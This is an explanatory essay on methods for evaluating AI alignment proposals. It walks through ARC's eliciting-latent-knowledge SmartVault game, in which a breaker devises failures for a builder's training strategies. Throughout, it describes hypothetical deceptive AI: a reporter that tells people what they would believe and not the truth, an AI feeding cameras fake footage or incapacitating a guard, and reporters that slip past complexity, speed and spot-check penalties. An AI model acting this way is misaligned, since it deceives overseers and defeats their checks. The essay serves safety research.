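# Searching for counterexamples to AI alignment proposals, compared with counting their assumptions

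## Two ways to judge an alignment proposal

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that try to do what their developers and users want. Developers train a modern AI system by adjusting billions of numbers until its output scores well, rather than programming its behaviour line by line, and afterwards they only partly understand what it has learned to aim for. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group Paul Christiano founded in 2021, wants to train models to be helpful and honest, and worries that a powerful model might instead try to manipulate and deceive people.

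An alignment proposal is a plan for getting an honest model rather than a deceptive one. It usually centres on a training strategy, which is a procedure for training the system together with a reason to expect the result to be honest or safe. Researchers have made many such proposals and disagree about which deserve further work. One way to judge a proposal is to list its assumptions and ask how likely it is that all of them are true. Another is to try to describe a concrete situation in which the proposal would fail.

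Both methods assess a proposal on paper, without trying it out. With today's models, developers do try proposals out and correct whatever goes wrong, but nobody could undo a failure in a sufficiently capable system. *Giving AIs safe motivations* distinguishes safe inputs from dangerous ones. On a safe input, even a badly motivated AI can do little harm, so developers can watch it and retrain it. A dangerous input gives the AI a real opportunity to do great harm, for instance by copying itself to computers that nobody supervises. Developers cannot test dangerous inputs directly, because the test itself could cause the harm. They have to infer what the AI would do from its behaviour on safe inputs, but an AI that is only pretending to share their aims will behave well wherever it expects to be watched, which makes that inference unreliable. Good behaviour therefore has to carry over to dangerous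 inputs on what *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* calls the "first safety-critical try".

Cold Takes' *High-level hopes for AI alignment* compares the situation to that of King Lear, who had to decide how much power to give each daughter before he could see what she would do with it. It also compares experiments on weak AI systems to studying human medicine only on lab mice. The second comparison is somewhat weaker now, since recent models do deceive people in experiments, but Lear's problem remains. Abram Demski (2022) puts the problem more bluntly in the discussion under *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, saying that it is easy to imagine a failure so extreme that humanity gets only one attempt.

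It is debatable how sharp the line is between correctable and uncorrectable failures. ARC grants that practitioners may adapt before the failures it expects become catastrophic. In *My research methodology* (2021), Christiano expected practical work to exceed theoretical work by orders of magnitude, even if somebody found a really good algorithm on paper. But a bad plan is easier to discard before anyone has built it, and that alone would justify reading plans with some care.

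### The assumption inventory

An assumption inventory is a list of the unverified premises a proposal needs. People who use inventories to compare proposals often count the premises or weight them by how doubtful they are.

Christiano uses a simple strategy as an example. An AI observes the world through cameras and acts through motors. One model learns to predict what the cameras will show after a given series of actions. People watch the predicted videos and rate them, and a second model learns to predict the ratings. When the AI is deployed, it searches for plans whose predicted videos would get high ratings.

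A list of this strategy's assumptions might have four entries: the first model accurately predicts what the cameras will show; the second model accurately predicts people's ratings, even for videos unlike any they have rated; everything that matters shows up on camera; and people who watch a video of a bad outcome recognise it as bad. If each assumption had a 90 percent chance of being true, and the four were independent, the chance that all four were true would be about 66 percent. With ten such assumptions, it would fall to 35 percent.

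Engineers use safety cases, which are similar to this list but more formal. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. *Safety Cases* (2024) describes how AI developers could write one by splitting the overall claim into subclaims and drawing the connections between them as a flow chart. Developers can also assign a probability to each box and combine these to estimate the total risk.

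Demski describes what a good argument of this kind would look like. He reserves the word "robust" for a plan whose argument has at least these properties:

1. It states its assumptions clearly.
2. Each assumption is as plausible as the author can make it, since any doubt about it is a possible failure.
3. It uses as few assumptions as it can.
4. Every step of the reasoning is sound.
5. It ends in a safety guarantee that means something.

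He wants few assumptions because each additional one adds a way for the plan to fail, as the multiplication above shows. The count itself is less reliable than this reasoning, because an author can shorten the list by combining two premises into one sentence without making the plan any safer.

Demski illustrates economy with the quantilizer, an AI designed not to simply pick the best action it can find. The AI starts with the actions that a trusted person might take, each with its probability. It ranks them by how well they serve the goal, keeps the top fraction *q*, and chooses at random from that fraction in proportion to the original probabilities. No action is then more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was for the person. So if the person would cause a catastrophe with probability *p*, the AI causes one with probability at most *p*/*q*. If *p* is one in a million and *q* is one in a hundred,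 the limit is one in ten thousand.

This argument is attractive because it assumes only that the trusted person would rarely cause a catastrophe and that the AI really does choose in the way described. It doesn't require a definition of "catastrophe", which is the premise most people would expect to get wrong. But as *q* shrinks, the AI picks better actions and the guarantee weakens, until at some point it guarantees nothing. Demski's properties can conflict in this way, since it is easy to make few assumptions if one accepts a less capable system or a weaker conclusion.

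### Counterexample search

Counterexample search means judging a proposal by looking for a case in which it fails. A counterexample, or failure story, consists of a partly specified hypothetical world and the bad behaviour that the training strategy would produce there. Christiano describes his research as alternating between trying to "think of a plausible alignment algorithm" and trying to "think of a plausible story about how it fails." He is most concerned about what he calls egregious misalignment, in which an AI strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. ARC later presented the same procedure as a game between a builder, who proposes strategies, and a breaker, who looks for ways they could fail.

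In his failure story for the camera strategy, the predicting model comes to understand the world better than the human raters do. Some of the AI's possible plans gain influence in ways that are obvious to the model but that the raters can't see. The AI could use that influence to tamper with the cameras and feed them fake footage, which can look better than any future the AI could actually bring about. A search for the video that people would rate highest therefore selects the fake footage.

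Christiano then tests the story by adding detail. Perhaps the AI changes some configuration files, which opens a security hole that no human reader would notice, or sends an innocent-looking email that enlists an outside attacker. If the details contradicted each other or something he knew about the world, he would have reason to drop the story. They do not, so he looks for a better strategy, even though he considered this sort of failure far from certain (he thought it "pretty likely eventually").

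The inventory already included the premise that people recognise a bad outcome when they watch one, and 90 percent might be a fair figure for everyday tasks. The story adds a mechanism that connects the premises. The AI searches for highly rated videos, so it seeks out cases in which the raters are wrong, and the better it searches, the less reliable the 90 percent figure becomes. Somebody estimating each premise's probability separately could easily miss this.

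Christiano judges proposals by the worst case. He rules out a strategy if there is even one plausible story of how it could fail, however unlikely the failure is. He also rejects strategies that are not competitive, meaning that they need much more computation than training the same system without the safety measure. Many people told him that his task was impossible. He put the chance of finding a strategy with no plausible failure story at 25 to 50 percent, based on what he admitted was "a soup of optimistic intuitions".

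The high bar makes some of the work easier. It often takes less effort to think of one way an algorithm could fail than to predict how it will behave in practice. Researchers can also use simple or extreme toy cases, because a strategy that should always work should work there too, and they don't have to forecast what future AI will look like. One reader of the post objected that the method's speed is misleading, because a safe strategy has to survive every plausible story about how it could fail, and knowing that it does would require understanding its behaviour after all. That seems right, but the objection only starts to matter once a strategy has survived the first few attacks. ARC notes that the method may also completely miss strategies that work because of some structure that real models happen to have.

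Whether the worst case is the right standard depends on why one adopts it, and *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* separates several reasons that people often conflate. Suppose a misaligned AI already exists and ten clever people check its proposed actions for hidden tricks. The AI will look for a trick that they miss, so it doesn't help that harmful actions are a tiny share of all possible actions. The training process, by contrast, adjusts the model step by step and has no intention of harming anyone. If half of the models it might produce are safe, the chance of getting a safe one is about half, so it matters how common the bad models are. A researcher may also assume the worst because a solution to the hardest version of a problem will cover the easier versions, as cryptographers do when they suppose that an eavesdropper reads every message.

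Christiano mostly uses the worst case in this last way, and readers who miss this tend to mistake failure stories for forecasts. Demski gives the example of wireheading, in which an AI seizes control of the signal that rewards it. Researchers claim only that the reward signal cannot by itself rule out such a system, but a newcomer could conclude from the literature that they confidently expect wireheading from AI systems trained by reward.

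### How much searching is enough

Computer security calls this habit of mind the security mindset. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier, quoted in Arbital's *AI safety mindset*, contrasts it with ordinary engineering and says it "involves thinking about how things can be made to fail." Arbital applies the idea to AI because a system smarter than its designers may get around their precautions in ways they did not foresee. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the security mindset's most insistent advocate in AI alignment, wants both a search for flaws and a good reason to believe there are none.

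A commenter on Christiano's post tried to place his method on a scale of caution with five standards. The standards differ in what has to happen before researchers are satisfied with a proposal.

| Standard | Researchers are satisfied when | Who the commenter had in mind |
|---|---|---|
| Naive alignment | they can tell a story about how the proposal works | many AI labs, in practice |
| Typical-case alignment | they have tried hard to think of failures, and failure still does not look like the most likely outcome | the better labs, with large and respected safety teams |
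| Worst-case alignment | they have tried hard and cannot think of a plausible failure | Christiano |
| Ordinary paranoia | they cannot think of any failure that is logically and physically possible | nobody in particular |
| Security mindset | they have met the standard of ordinary paranoia and can also write a premise-and-conclusion argument that the proposal will not fail | the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky's research group, with traces in Christiano |

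The commenter said each premise of the argument in the last row should be fairly concrete, free of value-laden concepts, and very likely true. Such an argument is close to an assumption inventory that meets Demski's requirements.

Christiano replied that he saw no great difference between worst-case alignment and ordinary paranoia. Plausibility is a matter of degree, and as work proceeds, the most plausible remaining failure should become less plausible until it is obviously no threat. He regarded the premise-and-conclusion argument as a more distant stopping point of the same work, not a different method. After searching unsuccessfully for failure stories for a while, a researcher can start to ask why they seem impossible and try to write the reason down as an argument. He added that the more distant the stopping point, the more he expected experiments to take over from theory. He did not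 expect ever to have a proof of safety. At best, he hoped for some convincing arguments and some years in which people tried and failed to find a plausible failure story.

On this account the written argument comes late, but Christiano and Demski both use assumptions well before that. When Christiano finds that a failure story conflicts with something he believes about the world, he may adopt that belief as an explicit assumption and reject every story that violates it. Demski has the builder state assumptions from the start, so that the breaker can attack them with counterexamples or show that they do not imply safety.

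A search for failures might replace the list of assumptions, so that a proposal that has survived enough attacks needs no separate account of what it assumes. Or the search might only produce a better list, one that contains the premises the proposal really depends on.

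## The SmartVault: one complete round of the game

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) works through a full round of the game between builder and breaker, using a more detailed version of the camera strategy. The paper is about how to train an AI to report what it knows, including what its human overseers cannot check, a problem it calls eliciting latent knowledge (ELK).

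### The vault

The SmartVault is an imaginary building that protects a diamond. It has a camera and many actuators (devices that can move, lock or trap things). Its owners can watch the room through the camera, but they don't know how to operate the actuators well enough to stop a skilled thief, so they train an AI to operate them.

The core of this AI is the predictor. It takes what the camera has shown so far and a sequence of actions the vault might carry out, and outputs a video of what the camera would show next. People cannot follow most of the action sequences, so they rate the videos instead. As in the camera strategy, the AI searches for actions whose video would get a high rating.

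Some sequences lose the diamond but still produce a good video. In the simplest version, from Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), a thief tapes a photo of the diamond to the camera lens. The raters approve the video, so training rewards the AI for letting the thief succeed. A capable AI might also find subtler tricks of its own, such as swapping the diamond for a fake.

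More sensors would help, and Christiano and colleagues favour adding them, but they don't want to depend on them. A sophisticated enough plan could defeat every sensor, and they dislike the prospect of people adding sensor after sensor to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI. Sending somebody in to look has the same problem, because a guard is one more sensor. In the worst case, the AI incapacitates the guard and writes the guard's report itself.

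They would rather ask the AI. If the predictor correctly forecasts that the camera will go on showing a diamond after some elaborate tampering, then the tampering must be part of its computation somewhere, or the forecast would have been wrong. The predictor knows about the tampering in that loose sense. The raters could reject the plan without understanding the trick if the AI honestly answered "no" to the question "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Real language models may be in a similar position. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites experiments which suggest that they often have the relevant knowledge before they reliably express it.

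### The baseline strategy

To get answers, developers give the predictor a second output, which ARC calls the reporter. The reporter shares the part of the predictor's computation that works out what is going on, then answers questions in ordinary language instead of producing a video.

Training the reporter is difficult because nobody can reliably answer the questions that matter most, such as whether a plan nobody understands has secretly disabled the camera. The baseline strategy therefore trains the reporter only on questions that people can answer with confidence. A weak AI operates the vault, using plans simple enough that people can tell what happened from the video and the list of actions. It may sometimes tamper with the camera, but only in obvious ways. People label these cases, and developers train the reporter to match the labels, hoping it will still answer honestly when a stronger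 AI takes over and the plans become incomprehensible.

This hope is plausible because the predictor already understands the situation, and putting that understanding into words may be the most natural way to answer. Christiano described the same idea earlier, in *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, using the example of an AI that makes money for its owner. If the AI buys a stock because it expects a merger, it should mention the merger when asked. After seven years of conversations with machine-learning researchers, he had the impression that a large share of the optimists were counting on some strategy to make smart enough models generalise in this way.

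### The five steps

A round of the game goes as follows:

1. The builder proposes a training strategy.
2. The breaker proposes a test case, a partly specified hypothetical world in which the strategy might fail.
3. The builder describes the reporter that training ought to produce in that world.
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that training could produce there instead.
5. The builder may argue that the breaker's scenario is implausible. The builder can demand more detail and look for inconsistencies, or argue that training would produce the wanted reporter after all.

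The builder opens with the baseline strategy. The breaker replies by describing a world, but needs to specify only how the predictor works internally and how the people who label the training cases arrive at their answers. Other facts, such as who is president, don't affect the strategy and can be left out. In the breaker's test case, the predictor and the people both reason with Bayes nets, but their nets are different.

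A Bayes net is a network of variables joined by probabilistic dependencies. The predictor's net might have a variable for whether the diamond is in the room and another for the voltage on a particular wire. The predictor is given the first part of the video and the planned actions, and from these it computes probabilities for all the other variables, including the second part of the video. The people who label the cases have their own net. They see both parts of the video and the actions, and infer from these what probably happened.

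Some invented numbers show how the labeller and the predictor can disagree. Suppose the labeller expects the diamond to stay put, with the camera working, in 98 percent of runs, a visible theft in just under 2 percent, and a theft hidden by perfect fake footage in one run in 10,000. A video that shows the diamond rules out the visible thefts. The labeller's probability that the diamond is gone is then 0.0001 divided by 0.9801, or about one in 9,800, so the labeller says it is still there. The predictor's net also has variables for what these particular actions do to the camera, and it might put the probability that the diamond is gone at 99 percent.

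The builder wants a reporter that passes on the predictor's conclusion. ARC calls this reporter the direct translator. It computes the value of each variable in the human net from the relevant variables in the predictor's net. The human net might have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor's net might instead have a variable for every point in space that records what is there. The direct translator finds the point where the diamond is and looks up which human description covers it. Christiano and colleagues admit that they cannot say in general what functions should do this translation, or even why such functions should exist. They only need cases in which the honest answer is clear.

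The breaker's bad reporter is the human simulator. It takes only the two parts of the video and the actions from the predictor, runs the human net on them, and reports what a person would conclude. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes two worlds with identical video. In one the diamond is safe, and in the other somebody has stolen it and hacked the camera. Asked whether the diamond is still on the pedestal, the human simulator answers "yes" both times, because its answer depends only on what people can see. The direct translator answers "yes" in the first world and "no" in the second.

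ARC also worked out a version precise enough to write as short programs. It is set in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. The predictor models the individual cells. The people in this world see only the total number of live cells in each large block of the grid, and they explain the changing totals by objects that drift or flicker. When asked about an object, the direct translator checks for the pattern of cells that makes it up, while the human simulator computes the totals and infers from them what a person would infer. Few rounds of the game are this precise. Players may leave a step vague as long as they could make it precise on demand, as mathematicians do with informal proofs.

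The builder can then object that no real AI reasons by a single tidy Bayes net. ARC's short answer is that the scenario is neither contradictory nor physically impossible, so the strategy has to work there too. The builder could also say that a model would more naturally learn to translate. But predicting what a person would say is natural as well, especially for an AI whose main task already involves predicting people. The builder has found no inconsistency in the breaker's story and has no argument that training would produce the direct translator, so the breaker wins the round.

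The breaker can't win with just any bad reporter. A reporter that answers correctly in every year except 2022, when it says "banana", would also pass training if all the training cases came from other years. Christiano and colleagues leave such reporters out because they expect developers' ordinary techniques for discouraging needlessly odd models to deal with them. The human simulator is a more serious rival because it follows a simple rule.

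### Why training cannot separate the two reporters

Training adjusts the reporter to reduce its loss, a measure of how much its answers differ from the labels. Two reporters that give the same answers on every training case have the same loss, even if they compute those answers differently.

In an invented example, developers have 1,000 cases that people can check. Another 100 cases involve invisible tampering. Nobody can check these, and they are not in the training data. In this example, the predictor is always right about the diamond, so the direct translator's answers are always true.

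| Invented cases | Errors by the direct translator | Errors by the human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 checkable cases, all with correct labels | 0 | 0 |
| The same 1,000 cases, 10 of them with wrong labels | 10 | 0 |
| 100 cases of invisible tampering, scored against the truth | 0 | 100 |

With correct labels the two reporters tie, although the human simulator is useless for what developers wanted a reporter to do. If people mislabel ten cases, the direct translator is penalized for giving the true answer in all ten, while the human simulator repeats the people's mistakes and gets the lower loss. Collecting harder cases doesn't help if the same people label them in the same way. If developers added the 100 cases of invisible tampering to the training set, people would label all of them "safe". Even with no other labeling mistakes, the direct translator would then be marked wrong in 100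 of 1,100 cases, about 9 percent, and the human simulator in none.

Mistakes in the labels favour the human simulator only if a model can learn to predict them. If the labellers regularly mistake a reflection on the glass for the diamond, a model can learn the habit. But if a labeller hits the wrong key ten times at random, the human simulator cannot predict those labels any better than the direct translator can, and they tie again. Christiano and colleagues put it too strongly when they say that training would favour the human simulator if people ever made a mistake, as does Astral Codex Ten with its example of a single wrong label.

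Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) draw this distinction in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* and prove a theorem for each situation. They consider agents that score as well as possible even when circumstances change. If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every such agent gives the evaluator's answers instead of its own. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, a strategy that treats all equally capable agents alike may still produce the simulator. Feedback on behaviour alone therefore cannot guarantee an honest agent, even when all of it is correct.

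Friedl and colleagues' result is more general than the SmartVault case in one respect. They assume that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables, so the failure doesn't require an AI with alien concepts, only that people see too little. In one of their examples, an engineer labels pieces of code as correct or incorrect, and an AI learns to predict the labels. If code has bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice, an AI that learned to predict correctness will label it differently from one that learned to predict the engineer. In the breaker's test case, the predictor and the people had different nets, but the baseline strategy fails because of the difference in what each can tell about the tampering.

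However, neither the theorem nor the SmartVault shows how often training would produce the human simulator. As far as anyone has proved, the baseline strategy could work nine times out of ten. Christiano and colleagues say only that it is not obvious which reporter training would find, but by their standard that is enough to reject the strategy.

A list of the baseline strategy's assumptions would surely have included the premise that honesty carries over from easy questions to hard ones, perhaps with a probability of 80 percent. The round shows a specific way this premise could fail. A dishonest reporter fits the training data as well as the honest one, and more data of the same kind would not distinguish them. Rescuing the strategy therefore requires either a different kind of data or some reason, other than the answers themselves, for training to prefer the honest reporter.

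The inventory would also include labelling mistakes, but Christiano and colleagues mostly set them aside. The baseline strategy could fail even with perfect labels, so correcting the labels cannot be the whole solution. A strategy that favoured the direct translator when the labels were perfect would also tolerate some errors. In the invented example, an advantage worth three errors would survive two mislabelled cases but not ten. They thought that with enough care, and with AI critics pointing out possible mistakes, people might label a billion cases without a single relevant error. That seems optimistic, although people could decline to label any case they were unsure about.

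### What counts as a counterexample

The breaker must describe a reporter that gives a wrong answer, and must also show that the model understands the question, that the answer is plainly wrong, and that the model knows it is wrong.

A model understands the question if, for example, it can predict what people would say about almost any hypothetical case involving the same words. A SmartVault model that can predict how people use "diamond" and "still in the room" should therefore be able to understand a question about whether the diamond is still in the room.

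The requirement that the answer be plainly wrong keeps borderline cases out of the game. A thief who swaps the diamond for a fake has obviously robbed the vault. If somebody replaced the diamond's carbon atoms one by one over many years, people could argue about whether it was still the same diamond, so the breaker shouldn't build a counterexample on that. But ARC doesn't accept an AI's unusual way of modeling the world as an excuse for a plainly wrong answer. An AI might model a chair as a constantly changing arrangement of physical fields, with no notion of a lasting object. If somebody secretly replaced the chair with an identical one a minute ago, the AI would still be wrong to say that the chair looks the same because nothing has happened to it.

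Requiring that the model know better separates dishonesty from ignorance. Friedl and colleagues call an answer honest if it gives what the agent considers most probable, and truthful if it is true. A football referee who relies on a linesman's mistaken offside call is honest but not truthful. Similarly, if a thief fooled the predictor as well as the people, a wrong answer from the reporter would not count against the training strategy. The clearest sign that a model knows better is that it correctly predicts the consequences of an event while denying that the event took place. A SmartVault model does this when it predicts that the camera will show a diamond because a fake will be there, and then says that the real diamond is safe.

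Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of knowledge, and human judgement decides whether a model knew better. This would be a serious weakness if many rounds depended on that judgement. But the human simulator gives wrong answers to simple questions about things the predictor represents well, and that failure is hard to dismiss as a matter of definition. The strict conditions make the breaker's job harder, so a win is more convincing.

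### Why ARC works in the worst case

ARC wants a strategy that works whatever the model learns and however large it becomes, mainly because it fears running out of time. A method that works for human-level AI may fail soon afterwards, particularly if it depends on the AI being unable to outsmart people. Researchers may get no clear warning, and if progress is fast they may not be able to develop a replacement before they need it.

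The other reasons are about how research gets done. Work on paper is quick, and it lets researchers study failures that existing models are too weak to show. The second advantage was larger in 2021 than it is now, because researchers have since begun to test methods for eliciting knowledge on trained models. These reasons don't depend on fast progress. Someone who expects AI to improve slowly, with plenty of warning, could still use the worst case to find weak points with little effort, but would have less reason to abandon a strategy over one unlikely failure.

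Christiano and colleagues also expect the work to be useful even if no worst-case solution is found. In their experience, optimists about alignment tend to believe either that ELK will be easy in practice, perhaps because something like the baseline strategy works, or that developers can stick to weaker AIs until those AIs help solve the problem. Detailed failure stories give the first group something to measure and help the second judge how far to trust their methods.

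The game can end in two ways. The builder may find a strategy that seems to work on paper and is ready for practical tests. Or the breaker may find a test case that defeats every strategy anyone can think of and makes people doubt that ELK should be possible. Christiano gave about even odds that a worst-case solution exists, and a 25 percent chance of progress within a year that would substantially change the outlook. When the breaker defeats a strategy, the builder has to propose a new one. ARC's next attempts use richer training data and penalties on the human simulator.

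## Seven repairs to the SmartVault strategy, and how each was broken

The baseline strategy failed because its labels recorded only what a person would conclude from the video and the list of actions. If the labeller knew more than that, the human simulator would make mistakes during training that the direct translator would not. Christiano and colleagues tried this first, and turned to penalties after concluding that better data would not be enough.

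### Labels from the person who made the plan

In the first repair, a trusted operator takes over the vault's controls, tries to fool the people watching, and then labels the result. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could find. The operator thinks of three and uses one. An observer checks for three others, finds no sign of them, and concludes that nobody touched the camera. The operator labels the camera as tampered with, so a reporter that simulates the observer gets this case wrong. The direct translator gets it right if the predictor noticed the trick.

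The breaker replies with a reporter that simulates a better observer. This observer still sees only the video and the actions and reasons only with human concepts, but it does the best inference it can with them. In effect it checks for all hundred weaknesses. The reporter doesn't need perfect inference, which would take far too much computation, to tie with the direct translator again. If the predictor correctly forecast a normal-looking video, it must have found weakness number 9, and a reporter whose inference is as good can find it too. If the predictor missed the weakness, the direct translator also gives a wrong answer.

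They differ only when the AI can use facts that no human concept covers. An attack might exploit some property of transistors to corrupt the camera's memory, under conditions that look harmless to anyone who doesn't know the physics. Training the reporter on labels from operators, who know what they did, wouldn't help, because a human operator could only have carried out this attack by accident and would be as surprised by it as anyone else. A reporter that predicts the operator's answer would therefore call the diamond safe.

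This test case rests on a stronger assumption than the original one, because people must have no idea that such tampering is possible rather than simply overlook something. The repair is still some progress, since it handles tampering that a person could have devised.

### AI assistants and the cost of understanding

The next repair is to teach people the ideas they lack. AI assistants propose hypotheses, run experiments and explain the results until the operator understands transistors well enough to carry out the attack and label it correctly. The assistants might be untrustworthy, and proposals such as amplification try to prevent this by training AI systems only on tasks that people can keep splitting until a person can check each part directly. Christiano and colleagues assume that this works and that the assistants explain what they find as honestly and as well as their resources allow.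 A reporter limited to people's original concepts then fails on the transistor cases.

The breaker objects that the operator may need more resources to gain the predictor's knowledge than the predictor did. The predictor learned through gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a model's numbers to lower its loss. The operator would learn through something more like ordinary science, in steps that people can follow. For instance, a more powerful successor to AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, might take much less computation to train than a model that could also explain why a particular protein folds as it does.

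The difference in computation matters because ARC wants its strategies to be competitive. A strategy may use only a little more computation than the unaligned benchmark, ARC's name for the same system trained with no attempt to make it honest. Ideally, the extra computation should grow more slowly than the benchmark's own. The finished model must also run about as fast and predict about as well as the benchmark. If an honest model needed much more computation or performed much worse, somebody would have a strong incentive to deploy the dishonest version, whatever more careful developers did.

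As an invented example, suppose that training the predictor takes 100 units of computation, that a competitive strategy may use 10 more, and that teaching people everything the predictor has learned would take 500. The assistants can teach only part of it. The new bad reporter bases its answers on the best inferences possible with the best concepts people could acquire within the 10-unit limit. It gives correct answers whenever the operator and the assistants can tell what happened, and fails when tampering relies on the rest of what the predictor has learned.

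This counterexample would fail without the limit on cost, provided that the assistants could eventually teach everything. A developer willing to pay six times the price could ignore it. The break therefore depends on how two costs compare, and nobody has measured them, although it is easy to believe that predicting costs less than explaining. The builder could still win by showing that groups of people doing science can learn whatever gradient descent can, at a similar cost. Christiano and colleagues would accept such an argument but could not see how to make it. The breaker can answer "no" each time the builder asks whether people could have learned a fact in a particular way, and it is hard to catch the breaker in a contradiction.

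"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also considers imitative generalization, in which people adopt whatever concepts best predict the videos. This runs into an ontology mismatch if those concepts don't include diamonds. The paper then turns to strategies that don't rely on data alone.

### Adding a penalty to the loss

If two reporters give the same answers throughout training, only the way they compute those answers can separate them. The other five repairs therefore add a penalty for some feature of the computation, and developers train the reporter to minimise

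total loss = question-answering loss + λ × penalty

where λ (lambda) is a weight that the developers choose. It is 0.1 in ARC's sample code. With perfect labels, the direct translator and the human simulator both have a question-answering loss of zero, so training favours whichever has the smaller penalty, and any positive λ gives the same winner. The weight starts to matter when some labels are wrong. A larger λ then lets the direct translator disagree with more of the bad labels and still have the lower total. But if λ is too large, training may settle on a reporter that does almost nothing, such as one that answers "yes" to every question.

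The penalties apply to the reporter, not the predictor. When a reader suggested training the predictor to be easier to interpret, ARC was open to the idea but wary of changing the predictor's own penalties, because in the worst case that could make its predictions much less accurate, so the strategy would no longer be competitive.

### Complexity

The human simulator has to contain a model of how people understand the world and a procedure for reasoning with it. The direct translator needs only instructions for finding each human concept in the predictor's net, which seem shorter. Developers could therefore penalise reporters that need long descriptions. In practice they might use a rough substitute, such as penalising the sum of the squares of the reporter's parameters or stopping training early.

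The breaker replies by making the predictor bigger. The human simulator stays the same length because it depends only on the human net, but the direct translator may have to grow, with no obvious limit. For example, if the human simulator takes a million bits to describe, and the direct translator takes 200,000 bits plus one more for every thousand nodes in the predictor's net, then the human simulator is shorter once the predictor has more than 800 million nodes.

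| Nodes in the predictor's net (invented) | Direct translator, bits | Human simulator, bits | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 210,000 | 1,000,000 | direct translator |
| 100 million | 300,000 | 1,000,000 | direct translator |
| 800 million | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | neither |
| 10 billion | 10,200,000 | 1,000,000 | human simulator |

The builder can delay the crossing point by training a separate reporter for a single question, such as whether the diamond is in the room. The human simulator still needs most of the human model to answer it. If the direct translator for that question took 2,000 bits plus one for every 100,000 nodes, the preference would still flip to the human simulator, but only once the predictor had about 100 billion nodes.

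ARC's Game of Life example shows why translation might get longer. The direct translator has to store the full pattern of cells in each object, so its description about doubles when an object has twice as many cells. The human simulator only has to store how the object behaves, which takes a description that grows more slowly. With physical objects, a predictor might represent them as rigid bodies, then molecules, then atoms, then fields. A reporter that counts the people in a room would have to work through every added layer. Christiano and colleagues say that this example is not very realistic, and that the progression cannot continue forever because the physical world has only finite complexity. They expect other differences between human and AI concepts to have a similar effect.

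The builder might also try to lengthen the human simulator. The AI assistants from the earlier repair would give people richer concepts, and a reporter that simulates those people would have to include the new concepts. ARC was unsure how far this could go, since there may be a fixed limit to the complexity of what people can work out by doing science. The human simulator could also be shorter than the table assumes, because a predictor that forecasts human behaviour already contains a model of people, which the reporter might reuse.

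### Computation time

A penalty on computation time looks more promising. The human simulator has to reason through the human net to answer even one question, while the direct translator can look up what the predictor has already worked out. Looking things up may be slow if the predictor's net has, say, 10 trillion nodes. But the human simulator has become slower too, because it has to do the best inference it can to match the operator's labels, and cleverer tampering in the training data makes that inference take more work. The direct translator can reuse the results of similar work the predictor has already done.

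The breaker therefore needs a world in which the training cases are too easy. If they require only moderate inference, the computation the human simulator needs is limited, and translation will take more once the predictor is large enough. Harder problems exist. A screen in the vault might show a strongly encrypted message, which would take a prohibitive amount of computation to decode from the video. But the predictor could not decode it either, so the direct translator would have no advantage. The builder needs cases that are hard to work out from the video, that the predictor has solved anyway, and that somebody can label correctly.

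Christiano and colleagues could not rule out such a dataset, but they say this counterexample leaves much more hope than the earlier ones. ARC said it preferred time to complexity because it seemed plausible to keep generating computationally harder cases as predictors grow. Developers could also use a lot of computation on each case, because they would not need very many cases to rule out the bad reporters.

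Even a partial success would be valuable. If the fastest reporter used direct translation as one of several tools, developers might be able to extract that tool and discard the others.

### Reading late-stage variables

The next penalty lets the reporter choose which of the predictor's variables to read, and it increases with all the computation that went into them. The human simulator needs the whole predicted video, which the predictor computes last, because it has to work out what people would conclude from it. The direct translator needs only the variables that describe the diamond, which the predictor computes on the way to the video. The penalty also counts the reporter's own computation. Otherwise, the reporter could minimize its penalty by reading only the predictor's inputs and redoing the predictor's work.

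Suppose a thief puts a fake screen in front of the camera and takes the diamond, and the screen rips much later. The direct translator can answer "no" once the predictor's calculation has reached the theft, but the human simulator can't answer until the calculation reaches the rip, because the rip determines what people will believe.

In the breaker's test case, a careful thief first rigs the camera to show a safe diamond whatever happens, and will take the real one only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is rigged, it is certain that people will think the diamond is safe, even though the predictor has not yet computed whether the thief will take it.

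When each further variable takes a long time to compute, a reporter saves time by stopping as soon as it has a good enough reason for an answer. An honest reporter answers that the diamond is safe when it finds an argument that the diamond really is safe. A faster reporter also gives that answer when it finds an argument that people will *believe* the diamond is safe. If this shortcut ever saves time on the training cases, training can favour it, and the reporter will then report that the diamond is safe when the careful thief has taken it. This scenario is realistic, since a competent thief would tamper with the camera before touching the safe.

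Christiano and colleagues still found this failure encouraging, because the bad reporter has to be able to translate and only adds a harmful shortcut. They had hoped the time penalty would achieve this partial success. But they have no general way to remove the shortcuts, which would depend on the predictor, the people and the data.

### Working with many predictors

A direct translator works with only one particular predictor. To check for a diamond in the room, it might test whether the predictor's 38th and 187th variables are equal. If developers rearranged the predictor's variables, the translator's answers would become meaningless. The human simulator reads only the inputs and the predicted video, so it works with any predictor that represents these in the same way. ARC therefore considered penalising a reporter by the logarithm of the number of predictors it works with. Nobody could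 count them all, so ARC's algorithm estimates the number from how easily training can find a different predictor that fits the same reporter.

A dictionary detailed enough to translate a language also contains a lot of information about the language. Similarly, the bits that describe the direct translator may also describe part of the predictor, so the two together may take little more space than the predictor alone. Christiano had earlier proposed an algorithm with a similar structure. *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, which came out of joint work with Christiano, identified many problems with that earlier proposal and ways to patch some of them.

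The breaker beats the penalty with a human simulator that stores a description of the intended predictor. Before each answer, this reporter does a random spot check of the predictor against the description and outputs nonsense if they don't match. The reporter therefore works with only one predictor, which earns it the best possible score, and the check takes almost no time.

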